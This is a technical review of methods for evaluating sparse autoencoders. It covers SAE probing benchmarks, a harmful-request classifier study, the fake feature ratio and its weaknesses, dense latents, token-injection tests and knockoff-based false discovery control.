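### A comparison on 113 datasets

The sae-probes benchmark grew out of a study of whether SAEs improve on the probes that researchers already use. In that study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help most when training data is poor, because a probe that can choose only among meaningful latents should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

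Kantamneni and colleagues test probes on 113 binary tasks, which include identifying front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence logically follows from another, and spotting the phrase "living room". Most of the experiments use activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs for that layer. The probes use only the activations at the last token of each text and are scored by AUROC. The SAE probes are logistic regressions on the latents whose mean activations differ most between the two classes. The five baselines are logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using the original activations.

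In preliminary tests, the number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered, but probes did better with a higher L0 and a larger *k*. The researchers therefore chose the SAEs with the highest L0 at three dictionary sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and used *k* = 16 and *k* = 128. These choices favored the SAEs as probing tools. The effect of L0 also makes the score a problematic measure of quality, because a researcher could raise the score by giving up some of the sparsity that makes codes readable.

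In their "quiver of arrows" design, they imagine a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and applies it to test data. They run this procedure once with the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes improves the result only if the validation data leads the practitioner to choose one and it then does better on the test data. The procedure doesn't work when the validation data is misleading, so for noisy labels and shifted data they compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

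| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average test score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
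| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with translated or altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the harder conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets. This is weak evidence for them because, with very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. In a direct comparison of last-token probes, the SAE probe beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Results on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of SAEs, were similar overall, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

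One apparent success for SAE probes came from a weak baseline. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a synthetic bioweapons dataset when both used the maximum value over all tokens. Taking the maximum makes sense for latents, which fire when something is present, but much less for raw activations, whose individual numbers rarely mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues tried maximum pooling on 60 of their datasets. The SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6% against last-token baselines, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

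Across eight SAE designs tested on Gemma-2-2B, newer ones had slightly higher probe scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a blog post about the study, concludes that lower reconstruction error has not led to better sparse probes.

The study also found that high scores for single latents can be misleading. One latent had an AUROC of 1.00 at identifying short texts and about 0.99 on three tasks about the topic of a news story. Kantamneni and colleagues classify it as responding to text length. Someone who saw only the three news scores might conclude that the SAE had found latents for news topics. Another latent scored 0.82 at separating human from AI-written text but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space.

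A latent can also match the concept in the training data but not beyond it. For the "living room" task, the researchers found a latent that seemed ideal, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. It may be a good latent for the English phrase, but the benchmark score alone was not enough to tell whether it tracked that phrase or the idea of a living room.

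### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the same expectation in more depth on one task. They trained probes to recognize harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that a probe on a few meaningful latents would not rely on superficial patterns and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

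The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some prompts with harmful text harmless by changing the instruction, for example to ask only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as finding synonyms for words in the text.

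An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training set well. With five or more latents, the SAE probe nearly matched the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, and with about 20 it could fit the training set, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Choosing latents by mean difference and by an L1 penalty gave similar results.

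The team suspected that the original SAEs lacked latents for chat because their training text contained no replies from the model. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues also fitted probes to the reconstructions. With the original SAE, the AUROC of these probes was lower than that of probes on the activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstructions did so in about one in 20. Further training the SAE on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. A reconstruction test on familiar data alone, like most of those in the previous section, would have missed almost all of this loss.

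The SAEs also helped the team find flaws in the training data, a benefit these numbers don't measure. When the team inspected the latents that best separated the two sources of training data, one seemed to respond to question marks, and they realized that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other clues to the source before training the final probes. The ordinary probe also benefited from this cleaning and might have generalized less well without it.

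### How often SAE probes lose

These results can be used to argue against SAEs, on the grounds that their latents are not the model's true features. If they were, a probe on a few latents should do better than a probe on the raw activations, at least when the data is scarce, noisy or unfamiliar, but SAE probes do not.

The claim that SAE probes do no better than ordinary probes is well supported for the methods and models in these studies. It holds on average across 113 datasets and several kinds of difficulty, and Smith and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found the same when it tried to detect deceptive behaviour. But the evidence is less varied than the number of datasets suggests. The two main studies share two authors, and both mostly use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from the same collection. Kantamneni and colleagues chose that layer because the baselines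 did best there. A commenter on their blog post objected that some concepts might occupy a few clean features at another layer, and that ordinary probes can still work at a poor layer by combining many weak signals. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but expected it to make little difference.

According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets with SAE probes that pooled latents over all tokens, converted them to on-off values, and used the whole code. But the ordinary probes used only one token, and the on-off conversion made SAE probes worse in Kantamneni and colleagues' own test. Success with the whole code also doesn't show that a few latents hold the concept.

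Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, an interpretability company's page about finding personal information in text, argues that earlier evaluations may have underrated SAEs because they used clean labels and little distribution shift. This criticism is only partly fair, since Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels and the DeepMind team built its test around unfamiliar prompts. But random flips are simpler than human labellers' systematic mistakes, and eight shifted datasets are a small sample.

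Better SAEs might also improve probes that use only a few latents. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that computes each code over several steps, so that latents with overlapping directions can compete to explain the same part of an activation. On Gemma-2-2B, they report better concept detection from single latents than with any other SAE they tested. Their scores kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other SAEs' scores levelled off. At the largest size, their method matched the Gemma Scope SAEs after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. If these results hold up, part of the poor performance at *k* = 1 comes from how researchers have trained SAEs, not from the concepts themselves. But Vafaii and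 colleagues show an advantage only over other SAEs, which is easier to achieve than beating logistic regression on the activations.

### Whether true features would win

The assumption that true features would make better probes is much weaker. Suppose harmful requests come in 50 equally common kinds, the model has a separate feature for each kind, and an SAE finds all 50 perfectly. A probe on 16 latents detects 32% of the harmful requests and cannot distinguish the rest from harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66. An ordinary probe can add up all 50 directions and, if they are perpendicular, separate the classes perfectly. The SAE probe scores lower even though every latent is correct, because the label covers 50 features and the probe can use only 16.

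Marks, an interpretability researcher, makes a broader version of this objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thinks even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not give sparse probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

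Smith and colleagues became less sure of their original reasoning and offer four possible explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. The SAE may have learned the relevant features badly, or missed some of them. It may also represent superficial patterns as well as it represents the real signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the signal. Only badly learned or missing features would mean that the SAE describes the model poorly, and the team suspects a mixture of causes.

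If the SAE had kept everything relevant but spread it over many latents, a probe on the full reconstruction could have combined them. The drop of about 0.04 to 0.05 for these probes on unfamiliar prompts suggests that the SAE also lost part of the signal that generalizes, or made it harder for a probe to find. This supports the explanation that some latents are missing or inaccurate, though it doesn't show which ones.

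With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the features, so the labels are known to match them. SAEs still fall short of supervised probes in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), with a best F1 of about 0.88. A mismatch between human labels and the model's features therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind post and the 113-dataset study, replied to Marks that the size of the gap still matters. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had been slightly worse, but a large gap suggests to him that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Which explanation is true matters little for detecting harmful requests, but it is central to judging whether the latents are faithful. If the model has no single feature for harmful intent, a faithful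 SAE should not have a latent for it.

The "living room" latent poses the same problem. If the model uses separate features for the English and French phrases, a latent that fires only on the English one is correct. Logistic regression performed better on the shifted texts on average, so the activations contained information that remained predictive after the shift. That information may not have been a single feature, because an ordinary probe can combine many.

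A latent can still be real if an ordinary probe outperforms it, because the probe has an advantage unrelated to the model's features. It can use the labels to build whatever direction best separates the classes, while an SAE's latents are fixed before anyone chooses a task. An ordinary probe also requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it, whereas a list of latents might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

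Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, the grammar dataset, using a single latent. The latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but disagreed with some of the labels, and many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. The researchers then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The original labels, the probes trained on them and the latent all matched the majority vote about equally often overall, but the latent did better than the probes on the sentences with wrong labels.

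Logistic regression on the activations also found these dataset problems, which reduces the SAE's advantage. It flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and it exposed the punctuation problem in the AI-text dataset once the researchers ran the trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most strongly. SAEs made the search easier because descriptions of their latents already existed. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says that an ordinary probe would probably miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most useful for the task, since it produces a single direction while an SAE offers a list of latents, but presents this as an untested belief.

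## The fake feature ratio

The fake feature ratio (FFR) covers the whole dictionary and needs no labels, whereas sparse probes test only the few latents that best match a chosen label.

### The calculation

Cho and colleagues call a latent a "fake feature" if it fires too often on randomly generated token sequences. If $f_i$ is the share of this random input on which latent *i* fires, their definition is

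$$\text{FFR} = \frac{\text{number of latents with } f_i > 0.1}{D}$$

The fake feature ratio (FFR) is measured on 1 million generated tokens and averaged over SAEs trained from different seeds. A lower ratio is supposed to mean a better SAE. For example, if 14 of 12,288 latents exceed the threshold, the FFR is 0.11%.

Cho and colleagues do not state whether they draw every token in the vocabulary with equal probability or draw common tokens more often. They also describe the frequency as a share of "samples", which could mean tokens or whole sequences. A latent that fires only on the first token of every 100-token sequence fires on 1% of tokens but in 100% of sequences, so it counts as fake only if the samples are sequences. The README in their code repository does not clarify this either, because the evaluation scripts it describes are for other measures.

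Cho and colleagues' results suggest that they measured how often latents fire by counting tokens rather than sequences. A TopK SAE activates about *k* latents on each token, so the per-token frequencies of all its latents add up to about *k*. The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B have *k* = 48 and 14,336 latents, of which only four or five on average exceeded the 10% threshold. Suppose that Cho and colleagues had counted sequences of 512 tokens, the length they used in training, and that each latent fired independently from one token to the next. Any latent that fired on more than about 1 token in 4,860 would then appear in over 10% of sequences. The latents below the threshold could therefore add only about three to the sum of per-token frequencies, and those above it at most five, so the sum would be at most about eight rather than 48. Real firing isn't fully independent, so this is not proof, but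 a per-token count fits the results much better.

### From foreign training text to random tokens

The ratio grew out of Cho and colleagues' suspicion that SAEs are unreliable because researchers train them on text that is too complex for the language model or unlike its training data. The SAE's latents may then reflect patterns in the text rather than how the model works. Cho and colleagues compare such latents to hallucinations. To avoid them, they train SAEs on text that the model itself generates from only a start-of-text marker.

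The FFR tests this hypothesis only indirectly. If every answer in an instruction dataset opens with the same phrase, an SAE may learn a latent for that phrase. The hypothesis predicts this kind of latent, but random tokens almost never form the phrase, so the FFR does not count it. The ratio can detect the effect of foreign text only if that text produces latents that fire on almost anything unfamiliar, and Cho and colleagues do not explain why it should. They justify the measure mainly by citing earlier studies that linked frequent firing to poor interpretability.

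Each step in the argument for calling these latents fake has exceptions. The argument seems to be that random tokens carry no content, so a latent that fires on many of them does not track content and must therefore be an artefact of the SAE's training rather than something the model represents.

### What random tokens still contain

Putting tokens in random order destroys sentences but leaves the tokens intact. "Lion" is still a noun and an animal, and it still begins with L. A latent that responds to a single token won't count as fake, because it fires on only 0.002% of tokens when they are drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. A latent for a broad class, such as capitalized words, could easily fire on more than 10% and count as fake.

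Drawing tokens evenly also overrepresents rare ones. About 80% of GPT-2's vocabulary lies outside its 10,000 most frequent tokens, so about 80% of the random input would be these rarer tokens. A latent that responds to unusual words of any kind could fire on a small share of ordinary text and on most of the random text. Latents that respond to rare tokens are fairly common in early layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) links 53% of the polysemantic latents in the first layer of GPT-2 small to tokens outside the top 10,000, compared with 28% of the latents that encode a single token. Drawing tokens in proportion to their normal frequency would reduce this problem, so the sampling method could change the ratio considerably.

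Some properties don't depend on which words appear. For example, a model may represent how far a token is from the start of the text, and a latent for that position would fire as often on random tokens as on ordinary text. If a model represents whether text is gibberish, a perfect latent for that feature would fire on nearly every random token and almost never on ordinary text, so it would count as fake despite working correctly.

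The TopK rule causes a separate problem because it selects the *k* largest encoder outputs however poorly they fit. As long as enough outputs are positive, *k* latents fire on every random token, so random input can change which latents fire and how often, but can't reduce the total amount of firing. If a language model produced nearly the same activation for every random token, an SAE with *k* = 48 and 12,288 latents would fire the same 48 latents each time. Its FFR would then be 0.39% even if every latent matched a true feature. The ratio therefore depends partly on how varied the language model's activations are on random text, which is unrelated to the quality of the SAE.

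### The source of the 10% threshold

Cho and colleagues took the threshold from Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it for a different purpose. Smith's team wanted to remove dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens in ordinary data, because many of them seemed impossible to interpret.

Neither the TopK rule nor a penalty on L0 prevents dense latents, because ten latents that each fire on 1% of tokens contribute as much to L0 as one latent that fires on 10%. Smith and colleagues added a second penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency $f$. If the combined penalty for a latent is $f + f^2/0.1$, for example, the total penalty is 0.11 for the ten rare latents and 0.2 for the dense one. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, this kind of penalty removed most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

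The 10% threshold was already in use by then. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) found that in an SAE of the same size, fewer than 0.06% of latents (fewer than 80) fired on more than 10% of tokens, and that these latents tended to be less interpretable than others. Both studies use 10% as a rough boundary and measure firing rates on ordinary text. Neither gives a reason to think a latent is suspect because it fires on 10% of random tokens.

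A rough boundary is less of a problem in training than in evaluation. In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the DeepMind team's write-up of the penalty experiment, one commenter agrees that ad hoc definitions are risky but argues that ad hoc training methods are fine if researchers then evaluate the result by what they care about. The FFR uses the same boundary for the evaluation itself.

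Smith and colleagues were not sure that dense latents, those that fire often, should be removed. Interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose, but some dense latents were still interpretable. They thought others might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. They also suspected that the penalty might just split a dense latent into several less frequent ones that were no easier to understand.

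### Evidence that dense latents reflect the model

Cho and colleagues describe frequent firing as a known problem, but the workshop paper they cite reaches a more favourable conclusion. In *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) agree that dense (frequently firing) latents are hard to interpret, but argue that these latents capture fundamental signals in the model's activations. Many lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

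In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. If dense latents were a by-product of training, the new SAE should have learned a new set, but it learned far fewer. As a control, they instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. This is good evidence that the model's activations contain directions that are active on a large share of tokens.

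Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that each pair represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. The FFR counts such a pair as two fake features if each latent fires on more than 10% of random tokens. An AbsTopK SAE allows negative firing values, so it could represent the same quantity with one latent. This would reduce the count from two to one without changing what the SAE had learned.

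Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes. They did not test them on random tokens, but their descriptions suggest which ones might still fire:

| Class | What the latents track | Likely to fire on random tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Yes, at least for the start of the text |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage | Unclear, since there is no main idea |
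| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on which token comes next, some of which regulate the model's uncertainty | Yes, since the model still has to make a prediction |
| Alphabet | The first letter of likely next tokens | Unclear |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Yes, since random tokens include such words |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Probably |

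The evidence for these classes varies. For position, Sun and colleagues compared the activation along each latent's direction with the distance to the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They classed a latent as positional if the absolute rank correlation was above 0.4. For nullspace latents, they also intervened on the model by removing the direction of one pair. This made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect shrank when they froze a later step that rescales the activations. The model therefore seems to use this direction to control its confidence. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, but the activity of most is hard to interpret from the tokens alone.

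Context-binding latents seem to represent different things in different texts. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the directions of such pairs and had a second language model judge which concept the resulting text resembled. The second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. These latents may act as temporary storage for whatever the current text is about. Someone looking for a single fixed meaning would find none and might wrongly dismiss them as noise.

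Other work gives further reasons not to treat density as a fault. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for language-identifying latents among those that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language's text. A latent for French ought to fire on most French tokens, so whether it is dense depends on how much French the text contains. *SynthSAEBench* gives some of its artificial features base firing probabilities of up to 40%. This is a design choice, not a finding about language models, but a perfect SAE would need dense latents to match those features.

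Some dense latents may still be bad ones. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of those they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the subspace is real, the latents may divide it up arbitrarily. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, another workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different seeds find the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. The labels "real" and "fake" don't describe such latents well, because the model determines the subspace while the SAE determines each latent's direction within it.

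### No comparison with ordinary text

Because the FFR measures firing only on random tokens, it cannot separate latents that fire often on everything from latents that respond specifically to random input. The table shows four imaginary latents:

| Latent | Fires on ordinary tokens | Fires on random tokens | Counts as fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 95% | Yes |
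| Film reviews | 0.5% | 0.1% | No |
| A stock phrase from the SAE's training data | 0.2% | 0% | No |

The latent for the stock phrase is the only one that may reflect the training data instead of the model, but the fake feature ratio (FFR) does not count it as fake. The two latents counted as fake match features that a model could plausibly have.

The ratio may be little more than a count of dense latents. In the SAE that Sun and colleagues examined at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. The FFRs that Cho and colleagues report for the same language model correspond to between 100 and 111 latents. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different layers, SAE designs and dictionary sizes, and Sun and colleagues found more dense latents in the last two layers than in the middle ones. But we would expect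 similar counts if mostly the same kind of latent exceeded 10% on both random and ordinary text.

A researcher could easily check this by measuring every latent on both kinds of text and reporting how many exceed the threshold only on random tokens. If almost none did, the FFR would add almost nothing to an ordinary count of dense latents. If many did, they would be worth inspecting, although the gibberish latent shows that even these might be genuine. Determining whether a particular latent is genuine would take the kind of work Bricken and colleagues did on the Arabic latent. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they neither removed the latents they call fake nor examined whether people could interpret them.

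### The highest possible ratio

A TopK SAE cannot have a high FFR if the frequency is per token, because only *k* latents can fire at a time. Let *m* be the number of latents that fire on more than 10% of random tokens. Together, these latents contribute more than 0.1*m* to the average number of active latents per token, which is at most *k*. It follows that

$$0.1\,m < \sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i \le k \quad\Rightarrow\quad m < \frac{k}{0.1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{FFR} < \frac{k}{0.1\,D}$$

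For the GPT-2 small SAEs, *k* is 48 and *D* is 12,288, so fewer than 480 latents can exceed the threshold and the FFR must stay below 3.9%. An SAE would approach this limit only if nearly all its activity came from latents that each fire on just over 10% of tokens. An FFR of 1% is about a quarter of the maximum for these SAEs, so it is less reassuring than it would be if the FFR could reach 100%. The limits for the other SAEs in the study range from 3.3% to 4.9%.

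The limit also depends on the dictionary size. With *k* still at 48 but 131,072 latents, the FFR must be below 0.37%. An FFR of 0.3% would be close to the worst possible score for an SAE of that size, yet it would seem better than an FFR of 1% for a GPT-2 SAE. For SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents, the same derivation works with L0 on random tokens in place of *k*, though this may differ from L0 on ordinary text.

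If Cho and colleagues did count sequences, this limit would not apply, because an SAE with 48 active latents per token could activate up to 6,144 different latents in a 128-token sequence. Every latent in the dictionary could then be active in more than 10% of sequences.

Because the FFR divides by dictionary size, it also doesn't show how much of the SAE's activity the suspect latents account for. Fourteen latents are only 0.11% of a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. But if each fires on 10% to 100% of tokens, they make up between 1.4 and 14 of the 48 latents active on an average token, or 3% to 29%. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability scores that weight every latent equally. They imagine an SAE in which most latents recognise specific word pairs while a few others reconstruct the activations. If such an SAE had 131,072 latents, with no limit on how many could be active,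 and used 768 dense ones for reconstruction, its FFR would be about 0.6%, even though the dense latents would do nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, and the same weighting would make the FFR more informative.

### Good scores for bad dictionaries

An SAE whose latents never fire has a perfect FFR of 0, even though it reconstructs every token as the same vector. Its reconstruction error would show that it is a bad SAE, but dead latents can also lower the FFR without affecting reconstruction. If 100 of an SAE's 10,000 latents exceed the threshold, its FFR is 1%. Adding 10,000 latents that never fire, which *SynthSAEBench* treats as wasted capacity, lowers the FFR to 0.5% and leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

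Latents that never fire can lower the FFR of real SAEs. In the TopK SAE for Pythia-160m that Yin and colleagues evaluated, only 6.8% of the latents ever fired. If none of the others fire on random tokens, its FFR cannot exceed 6.8%, even if every working latent is above the threshold. Dividing by the number of latents that fire at least once, or reporting the plain count next to the ratio, would remove this distortion.

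Splitting a latent can lower the ratio too. If one latent fires on 30% of random tokens, an SAE could replace it with four latents that point in the same direction and each fire on a different quarter of those tokens, or 7.5% of the total. None of the four would count as fake, although the SAE would represent the same thing. The penalty that Smith and colleagues tested might encourage this splitting, so a low FFR after training with it would be weak evidence of improvement.

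The FFR's largest gap is that it misses artefacts that rarely fire. In a GPT-2 SAE with 48 active latents out of 12,288, the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens, so a latent must fire about 26 times as often as the average before the FFR counts it. Many of the problems may well be among rare latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which don't recur when an SAE is retrained from another seed, fire less often on average than stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also tended to mention capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words, while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings. Stable latents were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score when a language model used the description to predict where the latent fires. An unstable latent isn't necessarily an artefact, but the FFR ignores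 nearly all unstable latents either way. A dictionary of 12,288 meaningless latents that shared the firing evenly would have an FFR of 0, because each would fire on only 0.39% of random tokens.

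## Other ways to count spurious features

The FFR can flag a latent only if it fires often. Other methods also work for rare latents, because they test whether a latent's apparent meaning is right, whether its link to a label could be chance, or whether it reappears when a researcher retrains the SAE. Each method produces what looks like a percentage of spurious latents, but the methods use different denominators and define "spurious" differently.

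### Token injection

Researchers often look for latents that represent a behaviour by comparing two sets of texts. To find latents for reasoning, they might pick those that fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so they would also pick a latent that responds only to one of these words.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, test for spurious features by inserting tokens into unrelated text. They record each latent's highest activation in each of 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts. They compare the two sets using Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and keep the 100 latents with the largest *d* as candidates. For each candidate, they find the tokens that activate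 it most strongly in the reasoning texts and insert a few into ordinary texts. They then calculate *d* again between the altered texts and the originals.

The null hypothesis is that the inserted tokens make no difference. The metric is the share of the 100 candidates for which *d* is at least 0.2 and statistically significant at the 5% level. This share ranged from 45% to 90% in the main experiments, which covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

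A *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. If firing values followed bell curves, a latent at this threshold would fire more strongly on an altered text than on an unaltered one only 56% of the time. At a *d* of 0.8, which Ma and colleagues require for their "token-driven" class, it would do so 71% of the time. Counting only this class lowers the range to 23–66%. Ma and colleagues also inserted tokens in several ways, such as at the start, scattered or in short phrases, and classified each latent by its strongest effect, which gives every latent several chances to pass the threshold.

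The results also vary between language models. On Gemma-2-2B, 43% and 56% of candidates passed the lower threshold on the two reasoning datasets, but only 1% and 2% passed the higher one. On Gemma-3-4B, up to 66% passed the higher threshold, even though the SAEs for both models had 16,384 latents.

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why an SAE might pick up cue words more easily than reasoning. They model an activation as a fixed direction for the cue plus a random part spread evenly over many perpendicular directions. The random part represents the many ways to phrase and order an argument. A TopK code keeps the cue in full whenever it is among the *k* largest values, but can keep only a little of the random part. With 1,000 such directions and *k* = 10, their formula implies that the code recovers at most 17% of the random part's squared size on average. They present this as motivation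 for the experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

A token-driven latent can still be a good one. A latent that fires on "therefore" may represent that word faithfully, in which case only the label "reasoning" is wrong. For some concepts, a correct latent should be token-driven. For example, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied should fire when someone inserts Arabic words into English text. The test is informative about reasoning because inserting a few words doesn't turn a text into an argument.

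### The search for counterexamples

Between 10% and 55% of the candidates in the main experiments did not respond noticeably to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues call these candidates context-dependent, and they tested up to 20 from each combination, 248 in total. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, propose what each latent detects and then write two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contained no reasoning but made the latent fire at more than half the maximum it had reached on the original reasoning texts. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but made the latent fire at less than 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three of each.

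Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. Many of the latents responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic wording. The same procedure found no genuine reasoning features among another 117 latents from three other language models.

This is good evidence against calling any of these latents a reasoning feature without further tests, but the count of zero partly reflects a strict definition. A latent had to fire on reasoning, not fire on reasoning-like wording elsewhere, and keep firing through every paraphrase. An adaptive search will find exceptions to almost any imperfect latent. Even the Arabic-script latent fires on other text 19% of the time, though usually weakly. Running the search on latents with well-established meanings would show how many good latents it rejects. Ma and colleagues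 also limit their conclusion to single latents, since a model's reasoning could be spread over many.

### Knockoffs

A latent can also seem meaningful by chance. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the 5% significance level, about 1,600 will pass even if none is related to it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that have no real association with the label.

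The method creates a synthetic twin for every latent. The twins correlate with each other as the original latents do, and each twin correlates with the other latents as its original does. More precisely, swapping any latent with its twin must leave the joint distribution of all latents and twins unchanged. The method doesn't use the labels to create the twins, so they cannot add information about sentiment. A useful latent should therefore predict the label better than its twin, while a useless latent is equally likely to do better or worse.

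Enkhbayar fits one logistic regression to all the latents and twins together, with an L1 penalty on the weights. If $\beta_i$ is the weight on latent *i* and $\tilde{\beta}_i$ is the weight on its twin, the test statistic is

$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde{\beta}_i|$$

The method selects every latent with $W_i \ge t$, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_i \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_i \ge t} \le q$$

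and *q* is the target false discovery rate. This works because useless latents are as likely to fall below −*t* as above *t*, so the number below −*t* estimates how many useless latents are among those selected. For example, if 50 latents have a *W* of at least 0.2 and four have a *W* of −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 5/50, which meets a target of 10%.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% makes the method select either no latents or at least ten. It can therefore easily miss a property that the SAE captures in one or two latents, even though researchers would consider so few latents ideal.

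Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 latents, using 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2. He kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the correlations requires more sentences than latents. With a 10% target, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512 latents (25%). The null hypothesis for each latent is that it has no association with sentiment once the values of the other latents are known.

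### The latents that knockoffs did not select

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not show this. A latent for dates or place names may represent a real feature of the model and be unrelated to whether a review is positive. With different labels, the method would select different latents.

The method can fail to select a latent that tracks sentiment. If two latents always fire together on positive reviews, either one predicts the label, but neither adds information once the other is known, so the null hypothesis is true for both. The method also limits false selections but not missed ones, so some latents with a real but weak association will fall below the threshold.

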